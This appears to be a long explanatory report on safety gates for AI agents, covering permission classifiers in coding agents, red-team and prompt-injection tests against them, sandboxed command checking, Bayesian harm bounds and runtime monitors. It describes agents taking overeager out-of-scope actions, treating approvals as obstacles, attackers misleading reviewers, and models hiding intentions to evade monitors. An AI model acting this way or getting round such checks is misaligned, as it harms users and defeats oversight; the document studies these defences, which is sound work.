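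OpenAI separates the reviewer from the main agent because training the main agent to finish tasks can lead it to treat an approval step as an obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether one action should go ahead. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer rejected 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. The resulting 9.7% unsafe-approval rate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which came from real cases.

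Unlike auto mode's classifier, the Codex reviewer can read shortened versions of earlier outputs and look things up itself. This lets it find out whose job a number refers to, but it also means the reviewer reads text that an attacker may have written. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled it in some cases, and they don't expect this kind of system to provide guarantees. They add that it doesn't protect against a model that is hiding its intentions, since such a model might make requests that look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

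### Stating what the user allows

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the requests written by Ji and colleagues to newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and to a third agent, Qwen Code. They counted an action as out of scope if it affected anything the test's answer key did not permit.

| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
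|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Each gate judged its own agent's actions, so the table can't be used to rank the gates. It does show that their verdicts had little to do with whether an action was authorised. The Codex gate blocked 7% of the out-of-scope actions and 10% of the authorised ones, and there was no statistically significant evidence that any of the three gates could tell the two kinds apart.

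The gates often lacked the information they needed. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a certain range of support tickets. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only that user's own files, but this limit wasn't in the request. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule they broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A gate could not have worked out the rule in those cases without asking the user.

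This also explains why a better model didn't solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues switched to a stronger model from the same company, Codex and Qwen Code approved no fewer out-of-scope actions. Claude Code approved far fewer, but only because the stronger model returned no verdict in the slow stage, which the program treats as a rejection. Claude Code also blocked many more authorised actions.

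Next, the researchers added a sentence to each request saying which environment, owner and part of the software the agent could touch. When the gates judged the same actions with and without this sentence, it cut approvals of out-of-scope actions from 67–92% to 8–26%, and blocks of authorised ones from 10–42% to 2–3%. It had an even larger effect on the agents themselves, which proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs when they repeated the tasks with the sentence. However, the researchers took the sentences from the answer key, so every sentence was complete and correct. Users would have to write their own, and the effect of a partial or mistaken one is unknown.

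Codex rates how well the user has authorised an action and how much harm it could do, and some of the remaining errors came from how it combined the two ratings. In one run with the extra sentence, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, and approved 16 of them. Its stated reasons were mostly that the action was small or reversible. A designer has to decide whether low risk can make up for missing permission, and for a colleague's files it probably shouldn't.

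### People and the classifier on the same commands

Anthropic's main argument for auto mode is that human reviewers do worse. The company blames *approval fatigue*, the habit of approving requests without reading them, which also helps explain why Citigroup's trader dismissed a screen of warnings. Users approve nearly all of Claude Code's requests to run individual commands, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of its plans for whole tasks, so they evidently do read some of what they are asked to approve.

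Anthropic also gave the classifier the dangerous commands that its 1,053 paid testers had seen. The two sets of verdicts were:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier stopped 89% of the commands, while the testers stopped 13.6%. The testers' rate fell as sessions grew longer, but the classifier's didn't. The testers blocked only 5% of the commands that the classifier approved, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so having a similar person review the approved commands would have prevented just six more dangerous actions.

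An artificial test can show that people overlook a dangerous command among routine ones, but it is a less reliable guide to how often they do so at work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and they may have felt they were paid to get through the task. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what, which could have made them more careful or more compliant. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the decline over time comes from comparing different people. Those who saw the most prompts may include the ones who clicked fastest.

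The commands were also "clearly dangerous", which favours a classifier that usually recognises danger but has more trouble judging consent. Its 89% result is weak evidence of how it handles vague requests like those in Ji and Yang's tests. Anthropic also designed the comparison itself.

Anthropic also had another AI model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their mode, and some choose manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, quotes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when a session involves live infrastructure. If many people do this,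 manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if people reviewed commands as well as the classifier does.

The same article cites rejections in about 10% of Gusto's sessions as evidence that the classifier is useful. But we don't know how many of the rejected actions were harmful, so the rejections could equally have been mistakes.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is hard to justify given a 13.6% detection rate, unless people review a few important commands much more carefully than dozens of routine ones. The 39% rejection rate for plans is some evidence that they do, although users may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous.

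### Attacks on the gate

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spend two weeks testing it by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. According to Anthropic, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Apollo had withheld, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Because Anthropic had not seen these attacks, the improvement was probably general. The attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so the miss rates do not apply to normal use.

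Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) raises the question of when a gate should block risky code, though it gives no rates. The gate can block the code when the agent writes it, or wait until the agent tries to run or publish it. Blocking early stops a lot of work that would never have caused harm, but waiting leaves fewer chances to catch the problem.

Anthropic also paid a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 scenarios ten times each, in which a web page or other outside source contained planted instructions. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weaker evidence for the classifier than it seems, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time with every permission check switched off. At that rate, fewer than one of the 720 would be expected to succeed. Auto-review had a clearer effect on one of OpenAI's models,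 reducing the attack success rate from 19% to 5.8%. Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked about 80% of the time, according to Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*.

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, explain why attack tests can mislead. If the agent ignores a planted instruction, the harmful action never reaches the gate, so the test records a failed attack even if the gate would have approved the action. At each step of an ordinary task, their method presents the gate with actions the task doesn't need and counts how many it would allow, weighting each by the harm it could do. An irreversible payment to a stranger counts 27 times as much as a needless look at a file. A second score records how many of the necessary actions get through, so a gate can't do well by blocking everything. When Sharma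 and colleagues tried the method on auto mode and four other gates, they found large differences in how much unneeded access the gates left open, which could not have been predicted from how often attacks succeeded.

### Running the command before approving it

Caper, a gate built by Wu and colleagues, runs a command such as `make clean` somewhere safe instead of guessing what it will do. The agent works in an isolated container with no network connection. Caper saves a copy of the container's state, runs the proposed command and records which files it read or changed and what it tried to send. An AI reviewer receives a short report of these effects along with the user's request. If the reviewer approves, the agent continues from the new state. If not, Caper restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

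The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command. They also tested the reviewer with less information.

| Information given to the reviewer | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects predicted by an AI model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
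| The same, plus effects observed by Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When the reviewer had only the command's text, it could reduce harm only by treating every command as suspect. Adding predicted effects made it safer, but it still treated commands as suspect just as often because the predictions left it uncertain. When it was given the command's actual effects, it could approve nearly all the harmless counterparts of harmful commands.

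In the same tasks, 62.7% of runs in auto mode ended in harm, compared with 6.9% when Caper replaced the classifier. The researchers used an OpenAI model as auto mode's classifier, so the result compares reading a command with observing what it does, and doesn't measure the product that Anthropic's customers use.

Caper added about half a second to each approved command. It works only for effects that can be kept inside the container. Restoring a saved copy can't undo an email or a bank transfer, so the gate has to stop such actions from leaving the container and judge them by what the command tried to do. The report also covers only one run, and a program may behave differently the next time. Even with a complete report, the reviewer still has to decide whether the user wanted those files deleted.

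## Estimating the probability of harm when no fixed limit exists

The gates for coding agents return a verdict on each command without calculating how likely it is to do harm. For actions where nobody can write down a limit as simple as a line's rating, some researchers want a gate that would calculate an upper bound on the probability of harm and reject the action if the bound exceeded a set threshold, such as 1%.

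The probability of harm depends on how the world works, about which the gate can have only partial information. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives the gate a list of hypotheses about the world. Each hypothesis implies a probability of harm for any action and has a *weight*, the probability that it is true given the data so far. When new data arrive, the gate multiplies each weight by the probability of those data under that hypothesis, then rescales the weights to add up to one.

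### An example with a 1% threshold

Suppose an AI system in a chemical plant proposes to start a backup pump. A sound pump leaks on 0.1% of starts, while one with a particular hidden fault leaks on 30%. The gate begins with a weight of 0.5 on each possibility. Engineers then start the pump eleven times under supervision without a leak. The probability of that result is 0.999¹¹, or about 0.989, if the pump is sound and 0.7¹¹, or about 0.020, if it is faulty. The weights therefore become about 0.98 for a sound pump and 0.02 for a faulty one.

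| | Pump is sound | Pump is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Probability of a leak on the next start | 0.1% | 30% |
| Contribution to the average | 0.098% | 0.6% |

The weighted average is about 0.7%, so a gate using the average would approve the start. But if this pump is faulty, the real risk is 30 times the threshold. Bengio and colleagues compare the hypotheses to a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory. Averaging lets the other members outvote that one.

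Their alternative is to use the highest probability of harm under any *plausible* hypothesis. If a weight of 0.02 is enough for a hypothesis to count as plausible, the bound is 30% and the gate rejects the start. The average is still valid if the starting weights were well chosen, in which case about 0.7% of starts in situations like this one would cause a leak. The cautious rule protects against badly chosen starting weights, but it also rejects starts for many sound pumps.

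### Which hypotheses count as plausible

The gate ranks the hypotheses by weight. A hypothesis is plausible if its weight is at least a fraction *α* of the combined weight of itself and every hypothesis ranked above it. In the pump example, the faulty-pump hypothesis is plausible if *α* is 0.02 or less.

The main result tells the designer how small *α* must be. Let *p* be the starting weight of the true hypothesis, and *δ* the chance of failure that the designer will accept. If

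*α* < *δp*,

then with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest one under a plausible hypothesis, for any action at any time. For a 95% guarantee in the pump example, *δ* is 0.05 and *p* is 0.5, so *α* must be below 0.025.

The proof depends on the data rarely making the true hypothesis look improbable. On average, the reciprocal of the true hypothesis's weight never rises as data arrive, so the chance that this weight ever falls to a twentieth of its starting value is at most one in 20, however long the gate runs. If the designer sets *α* at 0.01, two more starts without a leak would bring the faulty-pump hypothesis below that level, and the gate would approve the next start. A faulty pump would get through 13 starts without a leak only about 1% of the time.

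The guarantee holds even if the observations depend on one another, as they do when an agent's actions determine what it sees next. It requires the true hypothesis to be on the list with a starting weight above zero, and the gate to calculate the weights exactly. A long list makes the gate very cautious. With 1,000 hypotheses of equal starting weight, a 95% guarantee needs an *α* below 0.00005, so a hypothesis with a weight of one in 20,000 could block an action.

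Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations. Here the gate picks the single hypothesis with the highest product of weight and probability of harm. In the pump example the products are 0.00098 and 0.006, so this rule also uses the 30% figure. The resulting bound is certain to hold once the gate has enough data, but the theorem doesn't say how much is enough. (The cooling controller that rejected actions when its ten networks disagreed used a rougher form of the same caution.)

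### The exploding bandit

In the experiment, an agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 turns. Each action gave a random reward whose average depended on ten hidden yes-or-no settings, so the gate had 1,024 hypotheses to evaluate. If a reward exceeded a certain level, the "bandit" (a standard name for problems that resemble choosing among slot machines) exploded and the episode ended, so the actions with the highest average rewards were also the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes with each gate at several thresholds.

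One gate used the true hypothesis, which would be unknown in practice. It allowed almost no explosions at low thresholds but many at a threshold of 10%, because an agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 turns has a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. Even at 1% per turn, the chance would be 22%. A designer therefore has to set the threshold according to how many actions the agent will take, even when the estimates are accurate.

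The weighted-average gate also prevented explosions at low thresholds and allowed many at higher ones. The cautious gate's results depended mostly on *α*. When *α* was close to zero, it rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely exploded and earned little. When *α* was close to one, it rejected very little. At values in between, it performed much like the weighted-average gate, sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward, and sometimes the reverse.

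The theorem gave no guarantee in most of that range, where *α* was above about 0.001, because each hypothesis started with a weight of 1/1,024. The bound held more often than the theorem required, but at high values of *α* the gate usually underestimated the risk of actions that were 50% likely to cause an explosion. The experiment shows that a designer can trade reward for safety by changing *α*, but it gives little reason to prefer the cautious rule to a simple average with a lower threshold.

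### Guaranteed Safe AI

The Bayesian gate is one version of a broader plan. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may miss failures and the system will meet new situations. They propose that developers provide a quantitative guarantee built from three parts, each of which can be weak or strong:

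| Part | Equivalent in the line A example | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|---|
| *World model*, which predicts the effects of the AI's output | Network model of the grid | Learned simulator that nobody can inspect | Model proved to be consistent with the laws of physics |
| *Safety specification*, which defines acceptable effects | No line above its rating | Judges' overall impressions | Complete description of what people want |
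| *Verifier*, which shows that the output meets the specification in the world model | Calculation of the new line loads | Improvised tests | Proof short enough for people to check |

In the Bayesian gate, the weighted hypotheses serve as the world model, and the verifier's result is the upper bound on harm. The guarantee can cover a whole AI system or a single output.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI, which began with a similar plan. It originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers". The programme has since moved away from that aim. In late 2025 it cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because many of the capabilities that phase would have developed seemed likely to arrive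 anyway, according to ARIA (2025). *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan that programme director Ammann published in May 2026, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

The programme now focuses on tools that help AI agents write formal models and proofs, with cybersecurity as the first application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding. According to the page, ARIA dropped a planned second round of work on physical systems, but existing projects will finish and energy-grid balancing remains a possible use. The programme ends in late 2027.

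### Scientist AI

LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, still intends to build the gate. Its design, Scientist AI, addresses a danger the 2024 paper did not resolve. If the gate is a capable AI with its own goals, it might deliberately underestimate the harm of actions that serve those goals.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes two safeguards. First, the training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write without imitating their motives. Second, the training process never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions. Such predictors should be rare, and the training does not favour them. Under stated assumptions,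 the paper proves that training is unlikely to produce one.

The argument is that the gate would be honest, but an honest gate can still be wrong, and the argument does not cover misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The paper also sets requirements for separating claims from facts but does not provide a finished method.

The 2026 design also measures risk differently, by comparing the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it doesn't. It withholds the action if acting would raise the logarithm of the odds by more than a set amount. Suppose a tank is overheating, and the chance of a leak is 5% if nobody acts and 2% if the pump starts. A gate with a fixed 1% threshold would block the pump, but the 2026 design would allow it. However, a limit on the increase alone treats a rise from one in a million to two in a million almost the same as a rise from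 1% to 2%, since both roughly double the odds.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test its assumptions. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a gate for other companies' models.

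### Holding a long-run error rate

Conformal methods work with any predictor and need no list of hypotheses. They collect the predictor's past errors and find a margin that would have covered a chosen share of them, such as 80%. If new cases resemble the old ones and the order of the cases doesn't matter, the same margin will cover the next error at least 80% of the time.

The order does matter for a moving vehicle, because each state depends on the last. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, therefore adjust the margin as the vehicle moves. Their gate uses a neural network to score how safe each state is. A negative score means the fallback probably can't avoid a failure from that state. Before releasing an action, the gate predicts the next state's score and subtracts the margin. If the result is too low, the fallback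 takes over. One step later, the gate can check whether it overestimated the score by more than the margin, which counts as a miss.

The gate sets the margin to cover a share 1 − *w* of past errors and updates *w* after every step:

new *w* = *w* + *k*(*r* − *e*),

where *r* is the target rate of misses, *k* controls the speed of adjustment, and *e* is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With *r* at 0.2 and *k* at 0.05, a miss lowers *w* by 0.04 and widens the margin, while a success raises *w* by 0.01. These changes balance when one prediction in five is a miss. If *w* falls far enough, the fallback takes over whatever the prediction, so the long-run rate of misses can't stay above 20%. The rate can be higher at first. If *w* starts at 0.2, the proved bound allows 37% over the first 100 steps and about 22% over the first 1,000.

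In one test, a simulated car using only camera images had 1,000 steps to reach as many goals as it could while avoiding obstacles. The table gives averages over 25 runs.

| Gate | Steps with an unsafe score | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive, target 50% | 54 | 1.0 |
| Adaptive, target 20% | 36 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive, target 10% | 20 | 0.8 |

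The adaptive gate was much safer than the fixed threshold by this measure and let the car make similar progress, though either gate kept the car from reaching most of its goals. But the "unsafe" scores came from the same network that the gate relied on, so the table doesn't show how often the car hit something.

Huriot and colleagues offer what they call a soft guarantee, which limits the share of misses over a long period but not the chance of a miss on any one action. Suppose a gate judges 10,000 actions, ten of which would destroy a plant. A long-run error rate of 1% permits 100 errors, so the gate could meet the guarantee and still approve all ten, which is an unsafe-approval rate of 100%. The gate also widens its margin only after a miss, which is too late if the first miss destroys the plant. The Bayesian bound covers every action at once, including rare ones, but only if its set of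 hypotheses includes the true one.

### Objections and replies

Someone has to define harm before a gate can estimate its probability. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that some borderline cases are disputed. They also warn that if designers substitute something easier to measure, a capable AI may find actions that score well on that measure but still do damage. But they argue that many uses need only a narrow definition, such as the production of certain pathogens by a DNA synthesiser.

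For broader uses, Bengio and colleagues would treat each possible meaning as another hypothesis. If a user asked a coding agent to delete "old files", for example, the gate could find it plausible that the user didn't mean a colleague's files, and escalate. The same method could help with tampering. As long as a leak sensor works, "harm occurred" and "the sensor recorded harm" fit the data equally well. If *α* is small enough, both remain plausible, so the gate can reject an action that would disable the sensor, provided the first hypothesis counts tampering as harm. The method doesn't settle whether 1% is an acceptable risk, or who should decide. Ammann treats that as an open social question, and the programme plans to research how the people affected could deliberate about it.

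A second objection is that the true hypothesis may not be on the list. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin when the gate's only hypotheses are that it lands heads 70% of the time or 30% of the time. The 70% hypothesis has a weight of nearly 99% whenever heads are five ahead, and the 30% hypothesis does whenever tails are five ahead. The weights swing back and forth forever, and the gate often assigns near-certainty to a false hypothesis. With independent data, the combined weight does settle on whichever hypotheses best match the data overall, but a hypothesis can match ordinary days very well and still be wrong about disasters.

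Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that using a world model at least makes them explicit and open to examination. The designer can also allow for errors in the model. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a plan that is safe in the model will be safe in reality with a probability of at least 0.999ⁿ over *n* steps. This bound is 99% for ten steps but only 37% for 1,000, so the reply is much more persuasive for short plans.

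Exact Bayesian calculations are usually impractical, and the gate must also search for the worst plausible hypothesis before each action. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network in advance to approximate both steps quickly. The proof assumes exact weights, so it does not directly apply to such a gate, and the proposer might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates. The researchers list this as an open problem, along with how to keep the gate from being too cautious to be useful. One idea is for a human mentor to demonstrate safe actions, which would reduce the weight of hypotheses that wrongly predict harm from those actions.

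The hardest case is a rare disaster that nobody has observed. It took 13 starts without a leak to reduce the weight on a 30% risk to below 0.01. If the choice were between risks of one in a thousand and one in a million, again with equal starting weights, it would take about 4,600 starts without a leak to reduce the weight on the higher risk that far. Nobody will run that many trials for a blackout or an explosion, so the result depends heavily on the starting weights.

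Evidence about other events can partly make up for this. Ordinary temperature readings can make a hypothesis about how power lines heat up more or less plausible, and that hypothesis also implies a probability of a blackout. Similarly, in the bandit experiment, the reward from one action gave information about the others. This works only if the same mechanism produces both the everyday data and the disaster. If it doesn't, a dangerous hypothesis may stay plausible indefinitely, and the cautious gate will keep rejecting the action. This is tolerable for a backup pump the plant can do without, but not for one it needs in an emergency.

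## What makes the risk of a single action possible to calculate

A gate that has to learn the risk from experience has trouble with disasters that nobody has observed. The gate in the line A example avoided this problem because it could calculate the load on each line from physics and compare it with a written rating. It also had to check only one command in one state of the grid, which is a much smaller problem than showing that the AI system would choose safely in every state it might encounter.

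### Twenty simulations or a million combinations

Rafy's test grid has 14 connection points and 20 lines, counting transformers as lines. If an AI system proposes to open one line, a gate that applies the N-1 rule simulates the grid with that line open, then simulates the loss of each of the other 19 lines in turn. That makes 20 simulations. Rafy's checks took about 0.18 milliseconds each, so 20 would take less than 4 milliseconds.

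To verify the AI system instead, an engineer would have to show that it chooses safely in every state of the grid. Each of the 20 lines can be in or out of service, which gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. A computer could simulate them all in about three minutes, but the right choice also depends on demand. Van der Sar and colleagues list 11 separate loads on a version of this grid. If each load could be at any of ten levels, there would be 100 billion patterns of demand for every combination of lines, and simulating every case would take about 600,000 years.

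Operators can also rearrange the connections inside substations. De Mol, Viebahn and colleagues (2025), in *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, count 178 such actions on a 14-point grid, which can produce about 390 billion arrangements. The gap widens on larger grids. On a grid with 200 lines, checking one action takes about 200 simulations, while the lines alone can be in or out of service in about 10⁶⁰ combinations.

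A gate has to check only the states that arise. De Mol and colleagues' simulations covered up to 28 days, or 8,064 five-minute steps. At about 20 simulations per step, a gate that checked one action at every step would run about 161,000 simulations in that time, far fewer than the number of line combinations.

Checking a proposal is also easier than finding a good one. According to *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of test problems for grid-control agents, existing solvers typically can't find the best grid arrangement because there are too many possibilities. In *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025), a neural network narrows the search by ranking 2,030 possible actions, and the agent checks only the top ten by simulating each one both with no failure and with the loss of single lines.

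Model checking systematically explores what a system could do. Engineers can sometimes verify a system without listing all its states, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of safety methods for language-model agents, finds that there are still too many states for model checking at realistic scales. According to the survey, run-time checks are the most practical option, but their guarantees cover only the next step or the next few.

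### Seven conditions

The gate could calculate the effect of opening line A because the case met seven conditions. Other cases met only some of them.

| Condition | A case that meets it | A case that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A closed list of action types | Rafy's gate accepts four types of command | A coding agent's shell runs any program the agent writes |
| A known present state | A broker can count the orders it has sent | False reports hid the true voltages in Xia's tests |
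| A model that predicts the effect | A car's stopping distance follows from its speed and brakes | Some of the cooling networks' forecasts didn't depend on the action |
| A short horizon | An F-16's recovery takes seconds | Switching off a chiller can matter for two hours, but the forecast covered 15 minutes |
| A written limit | A transmission line has a rating | A user never specified whose "old files" an agent could delete |
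| Enough time to compute | A cooling plant can wait five minutes | Spanish operators made 24 changes in ten minutes |
| A working fallback | A car can brake to a stop | Refusing the Spanish switching would have let the power swings continue |

A closed list lets the designer decide in advance how to calculate the effect of each type of command, even if the numbers in the command vary. The designer can also remove troublesome actions from the list. De Mol and colleagues kept only the substation actions after which the grid can lose any one line without an automatic blackout. This cut the list from 178 actions to 73, and the possible arrangements from 390 billion to about 330,000. Lines could still overload, so an agent with the shorter list would need a check on line loadings.

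The system has to be able to meet the limit. One of the 20 lines on the test grid is the only link to part of the grid, so losing it would break a strict N-1 rule whatever the gate decided, and the designer has to exempt it. The agent in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* similarly ignores one line whose loss always leads to a cascade. If all ten of its candidate actions would cause an overload after some other failure, it drops the N-1 test and chooses the action that gives the lowest loading with no failures. An agent that has to act may need to make that compromise, but a gate should escalate instead.

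The risk of an action is easier to calculate over a short horizon because small prediction errors grow with time. If a model's estimate of a drone's acceleration is off by 0.1 m/s², its prediction of the drone's position will be off by 0.2 metres after two seconds and by 45 metres after 30.

The computing time depends on how many failures the rule covers. After one line opens on the test grid, there are 19 possible single failures and 171 possible pairs. A grid with 10,000 lines has about 50 million possible pairs. The N-1 rule keeps the calculation small partly because it covers only single failures.

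Some of these conditions fail visibly, so a gate can reject a command that isn't on its list or that it has no time to check. False data and wrong limits, such as the ratings of the three Ohio lines in 2003, are more dangerous because the gate runs its calculation normally and approves the command.

### From one action to a long sequence

A guarantee about the next action can extend to any number of actions. This works if

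1. the system starts in the safe set,
2. every action that the gate approves leaves the system in the safe set, and
3. whenever the gate rejects an action, the fallback also keeps the system in the safe set.

The proof is by induction. The system starts in the safe set. Whenever it is in the set, its next step is either an approved action or the fallback, and both keep it there. The system therefore never leaves the set. Hobbs and colleagues call a set *forward invariant* if a system that starts in it never leaves.

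The gate never has to evaluate whole sequences of actions, which number about 10²⁷ for a single hour with 178 possible actions every five minutes. But it does have to check that the system stays in the safe set, not just within its limits, as with the car approaching the wall.

The argument also works for software. *Tether* (2026) describes a gate that decides what an agent may do according to a formal policy. For the policy used in its experiments, the paper proves that no finite sequence of allowed actions can break any of seven safety rules. The proof covers abstract descriptions of actions, so it protects a real system only if the software matches each real command to the right description. Because such policies are easy to get wrong, a user can name a bad state, and the tool tries either to prove that the agent can't reach it or to find a sequence of actions that reaches it.

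The conclusion depends on an exact model, complete mediation and a working fallback.

**An exact model.** Suppose the water in a tank must stay at or below 100 cm, and it starts at 50 cm. The model predicts that each pumping action adds 5 cm, but it really adds 5.2 cm. A gate that tracks the level using only these predictions will approve ten actions, and the water will reach 102 cm. A gate that measures the level before each action will reject the tenth, because the water is already at 96.8 cm and another 5 cm would exceed the limit. This gate's predictions are never off by more than 0.2 cm, so a safety margin of 0.2 cm guarantees that the water stays within the limit.

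Engineers can therefore assume that the model is wrong by no more than a stated amount, rather than exact. They then look for a safe set that the system can't leave for any error within that range. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety similarly sets a limit on how hard other drivers may brake. Schoellig and colleagues note that engineers can also describe the model's error as a probability. The guarantee then becomes a probability too, and it generally gets weaker as the number of actions grows.

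**Complete mediation.** The safety argument fails if even one action bypasses the gate, because nothing ensures that the action leaves the system in the safe set. Knight's router, for example, created its faulty orders after the firm's checks. Actions that each pass the gate can also be unsafe in combination. Suppose a line has 40 MW to spare and two agents each propose to add 30 MW. If the gate checks both proposals against the same snapshot, it will approve both and overload the line by 20 MW. The gate should wait for the first action to finish before checking the second, or count the first against the limit as soon as it approves it, as EU rules require for stock orders.

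**A working fallback.** A system can leave the safe set without anyone sending a command, yet many gates treat doing nothing as safe. In the line A example, the gate approved the opening in the morning. If line A were still open on the hot afternoon, line B would be 15 MW over its rating. The gate would have no new proposal to reject, and operators couldn't reconnect line A while the crew was working on it. Before approving the opening, the gate should have confirmed that operators could later shift enough generation to relieve line B.

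### When acceptable actions add up to harm

The induction argument covers only the quantities that the gate checks. On the 737 MAX, a gate that limited only the size of each MCAS command would have approved every command, even as their effects added up. It would also have needed to check the stabiliser's position.

Information can build up in the same way. Suppose a gate lets an agent report the total pay of a group of employees but not anyone's individual salary. The agent reports that a department's ten employees earn $800,000 in total, and then that the nine other than Ana earn $710,000 in total. Each report is acceptable by itself, but anyone who has both can work out that Ana earns $90,000.

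The solution is to make the accumulating quantity part of the state that the gate checks. For money or stock orders, the gate can keep a running total *T* and approve an action of size *x* only if

*T* + *x* ≤ *L*,

where *L* is the cumulative limit. The induction argument then applies to the total, because every approved action leaves it at or below *L*.

The designer must still decide when to reset the total. A limit of $50 million a day that resets at midnight would let a faulty program spend $100 million in two minutes, half just before midnight and half just after. A limit over any 24-hour period would prevent this, but the gate would have to record the time of each action. A cumulative limit also eventually blocks an agent doing a large amount of harmless work.

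Other harmful sequences have no obvious total. For example, an agent might read a confidential file and then email someone outside the company. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that developers can write rules about such sequences but usually write them in separate code for each application, which makes the rules hard to audit or reuse. The paper uses a general-purpose monitor that reads rules written in a temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order and timing of events.

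An attacker can also target the records a gate keeps. If a rule allows payments only to accounts that have appeared on an invoice, an attacker can send the agent a false invoice listing their own account. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* warns that rules that draw finer distinctions depend on records that an attacker may be able to write to.

The designer must also know which effects of an action to count. Dai and colleagues point out that an action can change which later actions are possible and how risky they are, sometimes after a delay. For example, a grid operator may use up the reserve generation on a small problem without breaking any limit. A gate that doesn't track the reserve would approve every step, even though this leaves nothing for a larger problem.

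### What a monitor can enforce

Even a gate with unlimited memory can't enforce every rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and can only stop the program when it is about to break a rule. He showed that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if

- each run of the program can be judged without comparing it with other possible runs,
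- nothing that happens later can make up for a violation, and
- every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call rules of this kind *safety properties*. They require that some bad thing never happens.

Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs to record only whether the program has read a file. But the designer has to identify every way the program could send a message, including obscure ones. This is another reason a closed list of actions is useful.

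By contrast, a monitor can't guarantee that a customer who pays will receive a service. Once the customer has paid, it can block everything the seller tries to do except provide the service, but the seller may then do nothing. The service might still arrive however long the customer has waited, so the monitor can never identify a violation. Similarly, a gate can prevent an agent from deleting a database before backing it up, but it can't make the agent complete the backup.

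Such a monitor also can't enforce rules about what an action reveals. Suppose an agent emails a supplier one morning. The email reveals nothing if the agent sends it every morning, but it reveals a secret if the agent sends it only when a merger is going ahead. The monitor can't distinguish these cases from that one email, because they differ in what the agent would have done if there were no merger. It could enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all outside email, but that would block many harmless messages.

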